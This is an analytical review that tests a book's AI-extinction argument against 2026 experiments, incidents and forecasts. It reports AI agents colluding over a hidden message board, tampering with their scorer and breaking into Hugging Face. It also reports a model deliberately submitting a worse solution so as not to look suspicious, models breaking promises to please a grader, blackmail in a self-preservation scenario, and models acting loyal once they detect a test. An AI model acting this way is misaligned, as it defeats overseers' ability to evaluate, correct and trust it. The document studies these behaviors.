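Researchers can also study training directly instead of by analogy to evolution. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test claims that have mostly rested on verbal argument. The team has checked the framework on several models and kinds of training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

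Reflection used a related equation, inspired by population genetics, to forecast Beam's behavior. Let π be the share of attempts in which a model shows some behavior. Let g be that behavior's advantage, meaning how much better those attempts score than the others, in standard deviations. The behavior's log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)), then change at this rate:

rate = k × g × π × (1 − π)

Here k is a constant that depends on the training setup. A behavior spreads if its g is positive, dies out if its g is negative, and stays as common as it was if its g is zero.

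Rare behaviors spread slowly because π is small. If g stays the same, a behavior that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. A behavior that never occurs can't spread. Beam rarely declined to answer at first, so Reflection had to give it examples of declining before reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores the same "rich-get-richer" effect.

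Reflection estimated the constant from a single training run. Using that constant and measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, a version of the equation for reward predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based only on the best score the model could already reach in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviors also predicted whether particular misbehaviors would increase or decrease when the reward changed. Reflection used these forecasts to remove minor faults like unnecessary formatting, so it has not shown that they work for dangerous goals.

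For the model with fallible graders, the equation is more precise than either comparison. While the graders believe medical myths, telling them what they believe has a positive g, so the habit spreads. After the developer corrects the 50 grades, a model that agrees with the graders earns the same marks as an honest one, so g falls to zero and the habit stays at the level it had reached. To remove it, the developer has to add questions where the grader seems to believe something false but only the truth earns a mark.

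*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, shows how variety in training could favor reward-seeking. A trick that works on one task may not help much on the next, but reasoning about what the grader will reward can help on all of them. With enough different tasks, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. But in the coin experiment, variety helped agents learn the intended goal. Both results can be right, because varied training eliminates habits that fail on some tasks, such as running to the end of the level. The intended goal and reward-seeking can both survive such training, but if the graders sometimes err, reward-seeking scores higher.

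The evidence from language models is mixed so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reported that reward-seeking grew during one OpenAI training run, but vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) did not find the same effect in the open model Olmo 3.

Equations like these are a better guide to training than analogies to squirrels or dogs, because they make numerical predictions that can turn out wrong. But people can only count behaviors they recognize, and two goals that lead to the same behavior on every training task earn the same score. The equations also don't predict what a goal will lead to after training. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, its author writes that a reward-seeker might behave very badly in new situations, or perfectly well if it asked itself what a good grader would reward.

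## What the behavior of language models shows

People can observe what trained models do, as well as compare training to evolution or describe it with equations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite several incidents from 2023 to 2025. The experiments and incidents of 2026 are much better evidence, though they support some of the book's claims more than others.

### The book's own examples

In a hacking test, OpenAI's o1 started a server that its testers had accidentally left switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as their example of an AI that "behaved as if it wanted to succeed." They infer that training an AI on hard problems makes it more persistent in general, even in situations its trainers didn't plan.

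The blogger cipher instead credits luck, repeated attempts and the flaw in the test. cipher adds that people can still tell such a model to stop, and asks whether it does anything when nobody gives it a task. The instructions explain what o1 was trying to do and the flaw explains how it could do it, but neither explains why o1 kept looking after the ordinary route failed, which is what interests the authors. A single case can't show whether this was luck or a habit. Even so, cipher had come to agree by the end of the book that superintelligence threatens humanity, because companies are deliberately building AI that acts on its own.

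Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a reporter in 2023. The authors infer from this that a company can release a model whose behavior nobody chose, and that its engineers may have no way to look up the cause. Critics answer that later chatbots rarely do anything similar, and that threats are human behavior, so a model trained on countless quarrels and stories about menacing machines may simply have continued one. The authors' inference is sound but modest. Sydney's threats were only words, so they are weak evidence that it had a goal.

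In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The book's supplement treats this as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues interpret it as an imitation of a real person. S.K. quotes an instruction xAI had allegedly given Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

Barnett and colleagues also dismiss the strange behavior that people provoke with hostile prompts, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such prompts. S.K. replies that Grok's instruction came from the company itself, and that whoever wrote it wasn't trying to provoke strange behavior. The case illustrates how poorly a developer can predict the effect of one sentence. But Grok's behavior apparently depended on that instruction, so it is a poor example of a goal that training has put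 into the weights.

The supplement's list also includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drawing users into delusions. Listing these cases together makes them look more alike than they are. Anthropic's scenario was a story about an AI in danger, and the models may have finished it the way such stories usually go. The coding tasks involved no such story, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet more likely cheated because cheating had earned high scores.

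Flattery also seems to depend on what developers reward. S.K. cites a test from August 2025 in which the Chinese model Kimi K2 was the least likely to encourage delusions. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own criticism, not on people's approval. In another test, Kimi K2 flattered users less than half as often as the next-best model, though Kimi K2 itself did the grading.

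### Three explanations

One explanation for all this is that training has given models alien drives, meaning goals that no person intended or shares and that mostly happen to coincide with helpfulness. If so, some bad behavior should persist even where no grader would reward it and no human would do it.

A simpler explanation is that developers have rewarded the wrong things. If so, bad behavior should increase during reinforcement learning and change when the model expects a different reward.

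It is also possible that models are imitating human text. If so, the behavior should resemble something people do or write about, depend on the role the prompt suggests, and appear even without reinforcement learning.

These explanations overlap. The book argues that a badly chosen reward can give an AI an alien drive, because the AI may keep pursuing whatever used to earn the reward. Imitation isn't always reassuring. S.K. remarks that if models do have human drives, aligning them could be no easier than keeping Germans from embracing Nazism. But the explanations predict different results in some experiments.

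### Siding with the grader

An honest model and one that only seeks a good grade behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI present a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders value.

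Both copies then faced the same task. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The more the copies' behavior differed, the more it depended on what the model believed about the grader. The researchers used training documents to instill these beliefs because a capable model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test.

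They did this with earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief on the odds of a broken promise was therefore:

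early version: (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 2.1 times

late version: (0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68 times

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

The same trend appeared with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding tests, later versions on average sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over the run, so the later versions weren't simply becoming more responsive to whatever they read.

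This is the clearest evidence for the reward explanation over imitation. All the versions learned from the same human text before reinforcement learning began, so imitation alone doesn't explain why the late version depended so much more on the grader's wishes.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the o3 that the public used, because these versions had no safety training. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others, and vigji's study of the open model Olmo 3 did not find the same effect. The experiment also doesn't establish why the late version followed the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights, and the researchers' definition of reward-seeking covers both.

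They also collected signs of the habit in other companies' models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Models don't always write about the grader when they take an action aimed at it. In the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took such an action in about 40% of cases but wrote about the grader in only about 31%.

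### Attacks on outsiders

Yudkowsky and Soares report that in July 2026 an AI from Anthropic used social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access). A similar incident at OpenAI that month involved hundreds of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at the company. On July 8, OpenAI began running a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat and, while doing so, found a way to exchange messages. Over the next several days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

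Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check their method. So they tried to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied were interested in altering those records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

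This incident strongly favors the reward explanation. OpenAI's test offered a score that some agents couldn't earn honestly, and they tried to get it anyway. The incident also shows persistence far better than o1's exercise, because luck can't explain hundreds of agents working toward one end for days. The agents recognized that the break-in was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the message board at the time quickly joined the break-in. This fits the book's claim that an AI can understand what people value without acting on it.

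The reward explanation accounts less well for why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, in order to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this unless it had nothing to lose. In some cases that was true. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that an agent's score was already lost. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". The agents may have picked this up from human text, since people often make sacrifices for their group, or from earlier training on teamwork.

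Evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which is not always complete. The incident is also a poor guide to how often released models would behave this way, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the message board. Many of the rest may never have found it, so we can't assume they would have refused to use it.

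The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

### Models that do as people ask

Most of the counterevidence comes from ordinary use. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training, often after giving it new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. They add that the behaviors on the supplement's list are rare.

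Both sides can be right about how common bad behavior is, because models that nearly always do what people ask can still produce bad incidents regularly. If a model did something alarming in one conversation in a million, most users would never see it, but a billion conversations would produce a thousand cases.

Ordinary use is strong evidence that models don't do harm whenever they can, but it is weaker evidence against the book, which expects an AI whose goals conflict with ours to act on them only once it could win. Ordinary use also mostly involves short tasks with a person watching, whereas the agents at OpenAI worked for days with little supervision.

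Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can be more informative than ordinary use, but the strength of a clean result depends on the number of tests. A model that would commit sabotage in 1% of tests has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰), but less than a 1% chance of passing 500. This assumes that the model can't distinguish a test from real work, and some models can. When researchers at Apollo and OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a choice between a grader's preferred coding style and a user's, it treated the choice as a test and used the user's style. A model that optimizes for good grades and detects that a test measures loyalty to users will act loyally during the test, so the result doesn't show how it would act in real work.

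### The authors' review after one year

Yudkowsky and Soares looked back at the book in *One Year Closer*, which they published with Duncan Sabien on September 16, 2026. Their account of the year covers coding agents that could do hours of a programmer's work, Anthropic's discovery that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and the agents that got loose at OpenAI from May onward. They describe swarms of agents that cheated on tasks, gathered resources, pressured one another, chose leaders, made sacrifices and investigated "their own mortality".

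The outside investigation confirms much of this. One agent organized the work of hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received assignments that traced back to it. Recruiters pressured agents into risky experiments, and some of those agents crashed or ended their own runs.

The word "mortality" suggests something like a fear of death, but the investigators give a plainer explanation in at least one case. Some agents arranged for information to reach the message board after they had submitted their tasks and stopped running, in order to learn about the scorer. But the review also covers earlier outbreaks at OpenAI, which Wijk and colleagues did not examine.

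The year's events supported the book's claim that AIs come to want things as they become more competent more strongly than its claim about what they would want. In the book's story of Sable, copies of the AI find one another and pursue a long-term plan of their own. Agents at OpenAI also found one another and worked together against the company's wishes, which many readers in 2025 might have thought far-fetched. But they did it to pass a test, and the break-in slowed once many of their runs had ended and it had revealed little about the scorer.

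Soares had called an AI's drives and its ability to carry out long tasks "basically one variable". The intrusion supports a connection between them, since the investigators call one of the models involved "highly-persistent", but it doesn't show that they are the same thing. Claude also persisted through a long and difficult job when it spent 11 days rewriting the Bun program, and in that case it was doing what an engineer had assigned.

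### Whether the drives are alien

The best candidate for an alien drive is a fascination with spirals. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes adopted a persona obsessed with them and urged users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. sees the same fascination in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and considers it a drive that people struggle to explain. A grader would have had no obvious reason to reward it. Imitation may partly explain it, since spirals are common in mystical writing, but that doesn't explain why models would settle on this subject out of everything in their training data.

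A taste for spirals is not dangerous in itself, though a persona that recruits its users is more worrying. The cheating on coding tasks, the late o3's broken promises and the break-in at Hugging Face did more to defeat people's intentions. None of them requires a drive as strange as a taste for spirals, since each makes sense as an attempt to get a good score.

The evidence for alien drives would be much stronger if a model pursued the same odd goal across many unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score and even after its developers had changed the reward. The agents that gave up their own tasks for the group come closest, but helping one's group is a familiar human motive.

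The reward explanation only partly helps the book's critics. It gives developers something to fix, as Reflection did when it changed how it graded Beam's answers. But a drive to please the grader is also a proxy in the book's sense, and better grading may hide it instead of removing it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model with this drive has no reason to do what its developers want when no grader is present. They also warn that it might try to seize control of the grading, and the agents at OpenAI had already tried to tamper with theirs.

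Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model to behave worst once it no longer has to please anyone, while Barnett and colleagues expect developers to have corrected most of its faults by then. The 2026 tests can't settle this disagreement, because the models in them were being graded or could expect to be.

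## Would warnings come early enough to act on?

Nobody can yet tell from a model's good behavior in tests how it would act when no one is grading it, so the hope of correcting AI step by step depends on learning from failures. For that to work, AIs have to fail visibly before any of them is strong enough to overpower humanity. People then need enough time to find and fix the cause before an AI that strong exists, and the companies, or someone with power over them, have to use that time. In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a visible failure that stops short of catastrophe but could change minds.

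### Seeing the failure

Many AI failures were visible in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face was easy to notice because OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A speed-up in AI research is much harder to see from outside, though it would shorten the time left to act more than almost anything else.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, sets a warning threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible reason. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that it already had. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"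 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So even with written thresholds, the company and outside experts could disagree about whether one had been met.

The public can't settle the matter, because it hasn't seen most of the evidence. Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did publish his company's record of pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting text. He explained that the data help competitors but that shared safety measures are more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz,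 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities AI needs for research are also becoming harder to measure.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

METR's team spent 11 weeks on the Anthropic assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration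 over the next year.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling would imply. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while computing power grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so tripling it with the same chips takes nine times the work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers who go faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

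The answer depends heavily on the starting number. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same steps speed up researchers' work only about 3.2 times. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results. By Amdahl's law, nobody can work ten times as fast unless AI takes over or greatly speeds up at least 90% of the job. Yet OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, agents may save a lot of time even when they need guidance, or the tenfold estimate may be too high.

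The 46% is still twice the 23% of March. OpenAI published the figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI called people "still central" to the work. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, probably ones they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all research would be lower. OpenAI had warned in September, in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

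Pachocki's data on pretraining loss show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

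A fairly ordinary explanation for the steep line is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its cofounder Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Mowshowitz likewise reads the data as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models got much better in that time through reinforcement learning, which this measure leaves out. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a very good year for pretraining with several unusually poor ones, and doesn't mean that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast.

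METR's result for Anthropic may have a similar explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that this jump came mainly from OpenAI and that Anthropic made the same jump in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second speed-up, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before April 2024, but they aren't. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It thinks AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued, but its evidence for this is redacted.

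Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) then reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI does a large share of the work while the remaining problems get harder. They may also differ because one is based on the company's measurements and the other on an executive's impression.

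There is a good case for some acceleration, but a much weaker one for a runaway process. Cotra calls her projection of superintelligence within a year "naive", and it depends on each gain speeding up the next. Some improvements to algorithms work only in very large training runs, so small experiments can't reveal them, and this could slow the process. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that it does but guesses that the effect is small.

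The time between a warning and a dangerous system also depends on how long AI stays near the level of human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons why this period could be short or long. In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. But chips could run short, and improvement may be harder beyond the human range, where there are no human examples to learn from.

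### How forecasters moved in November 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario they had helped write. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, and five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research as much as it did in the scenario at a date five months away.

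All of them now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They want the whole industry to pause because they don't think companies are on track to align such a system.

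Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. A surprise that large is a reason to change the forecast, but also to trust the model less. Their methods still give dates more than a year apart for the automated researcher. The model, adjusted to fit the new estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

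Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had spent a year and a half arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he confirms that he expects superintelligence by 2030, which he calls "a wild claim". AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

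Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that humanity had gone from facing a hypothetical future risk to facing "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". He put the chance of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies race ahead without precautions. If nobody slows down, he sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time. He also doubts that companies assess and govern risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

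Christiano's opinion carries particular weight because he spent years defending a soft takeoff against Yudkowsky. He now thinks the whole takeoff could take about a year, though he hasn't conceded that it will come in a sudden jump. Even a smooth takeoff that quick leaves little time to learn from mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano also recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee, so he has little to gain by asking OpenAI to stop part of its work, though he was speaking as a private citizen.

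These forecasts aren't independent, because they all draw on METR's assessment. Christiano cited it along with the recent mathematical results, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Futures Project, which publishes Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts, called the assessment its biggest single reason. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) also relies on it for a median superintelligence date of perhaps early 2028. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, these forecasts are all wrong in the same direction.

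Others moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against planning as if it were certain. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even Erdil's estimate is too high for anyone to count on having decades to learn.

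### What the warnings changed

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On August 18, about six weeks after it began the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

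OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models constantly test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

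These are sensible changes, and some of them would have made the summer's break-in much harder. But they mainly limit what a badly behaved model can reach. They don't explain why the agents tried to fool their scorer, or show that later models won't try. The September incident came after the August pause, so the first round of corrections hadn't solved containment either. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment, but not in three months, and probably not in time.

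Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but outsiders couldn't see the models, which could still speed up AI research. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

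The companies have also begun to discuss setting limits before the next failure. Pachocki proposed that each developer commit not to train past a certain pretraining loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but objects that the measure is easy to game, ignores reinforcement learning, and would push companies to do more of it. As of early December, Pachocki's limit was still a proposal, with no agreed threshold and no penalty for training past one.

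Christiano argues that companies may not be able to slow down later. He told Patel that their security is so poor that if one of them stopped with a dangerous model it only half understood, a rival government could steal the model or the methods and carry on. He reported that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, sees Christiano's assessment as a reason to take an imminent intelligence explosion very seriously.

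It is harder to forecast how companies and the public will react to a worse incident than to forecast the technology, because nobody can predict those reactions by extending a trend line. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares Kokotajlo's older predictions with what happened. The predictions about AI's abilities, including the move from chatbots to agents, mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly failed.

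The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Companies noticed failures, stopped and changed their procedures, as the critics expected. They then carried on, as Yudkowsky and Soares expected. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of its training. Which matters more depends on how much time is left. OpenAI took about four months to go from the July test to publishing new rules in November. At that pace, it could repeat the process about forty times before Erdil's median date of 2040, but only three times in the year that worries Christiano.

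## Is near-certainty of extinction justified?

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with roughly today's methods, but they give no date. The two claims are therefore not directly comparable, but the book's is far more confident, and several reviewers who take its argument seriously reject that confidence.

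### Hard calls and easy calls

The book's introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", distinguishes predictions that nobody can make reliably from those that background knowledge and careful reasoning can settle. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the hard calls include when superintelligence will arrive, what the headlines about AI will be in two or ten years, and even whether humanity has ten years left. They think it is an easy call that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence "anytime soon".

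Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident in the ending of their story about Sable, a fictional AI, than in its plot. In *Resources for Part II* of the book's supplement, they point out that each choice in a plot may seem plausible, yet a few such choices together make the whole path very unlikely. If the plot had ten turns, each with a 70% chance, the exact story would have about a 3% chance. They stand by the ending because they think many other paths lead to it.

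The thesis has no percentage attached, and MIRI likewise calls extinction "the expected outcome" without giving a number. Yudkowsky dislikes the custom of sharing a "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he objects that the number ought to depend on what people do about AI, and that two people with the same number may have completely different pictures of the problem. Turning a rough hunch into a figure may also distort it, and most people have no training in giving such figures. In practice, he says, people use theirs as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

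His first two objections are good reasons to say exactly what a number measures, but not to leave it out. A commenter on the thread thinks it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, and also thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident about that risk. "Everyone will die" also conveys a probability, but readers have to guess whether it is 90% or 99.9%.

Yudkowsky has given numbers outside the book. TIME reported in 2023 that he saw a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times profile from September 2025, opens with the reporter recalling that Yudkowsky, when they first met, gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. Neither figure is conditional on anyone building a superintelligence, so both include his pessimism about politics. If the 99.5% is taken literally, the ban he campaigns for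 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of saving anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the book's message that people can still prevent extinction, though it may be wrong to read a remark in conversation so literally.

Soares sounds less certain about the near future. When a podcast host asked in October 2026 whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he answered: "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point". Gioino (2026) reports the exchange in the Fortune article *Ex–Google engineer hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, along with Soares's remark that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. His answer allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by 2036. If he thought one would be fatal 95% of the time, a 53% chance of someone building it within the decade would put the chance of extinction at about 50%. We therefore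 can't infer much from his answer about how sure he is that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, which is the book's claim.

### Multiplying the steps

The usual objection to near-certainty is that extinction needs several uncertain things to happen. If there are five steps, the chance of all five is:

at 90% each: 0.9⁵ = 0.59

at 50% each: 0.5⁵ = 0.03

To be 99.5% sure of the result, someone would have to be about 99.9% sure of every step. Yudkowsky makes the related point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the future is hard to predict partly because the answers people want come from "lines of causality with multiple steps and multiple inputs".

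A blogger who reviewed the book on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the chances of five ways out, each on the assumption that the others fail:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to make them safe enough (70%).
- Better alignment methods work (70%).
- An AI tries something terrible before it is strong enough, and people shut it down (60%).
- The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

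The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger considers even this an insane risk, and adds about 8% for other ways AI could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

But 2.6% understates the blogger's probability for the book's thesis, which assumes that someone does build a superintelligence. That assumption eliminates the first way out and arguably the fourth. The thesis also assumes methods and understanding much like today's, which arguably eliminates the third. That leaves 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. So someone who claims to be a "rosy optimist" by the standards of the field gives about a one in four chance of extinction under the conditions Yudkowsky and Soares set. Nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about whether ordinary training would make a superintelligence safe.

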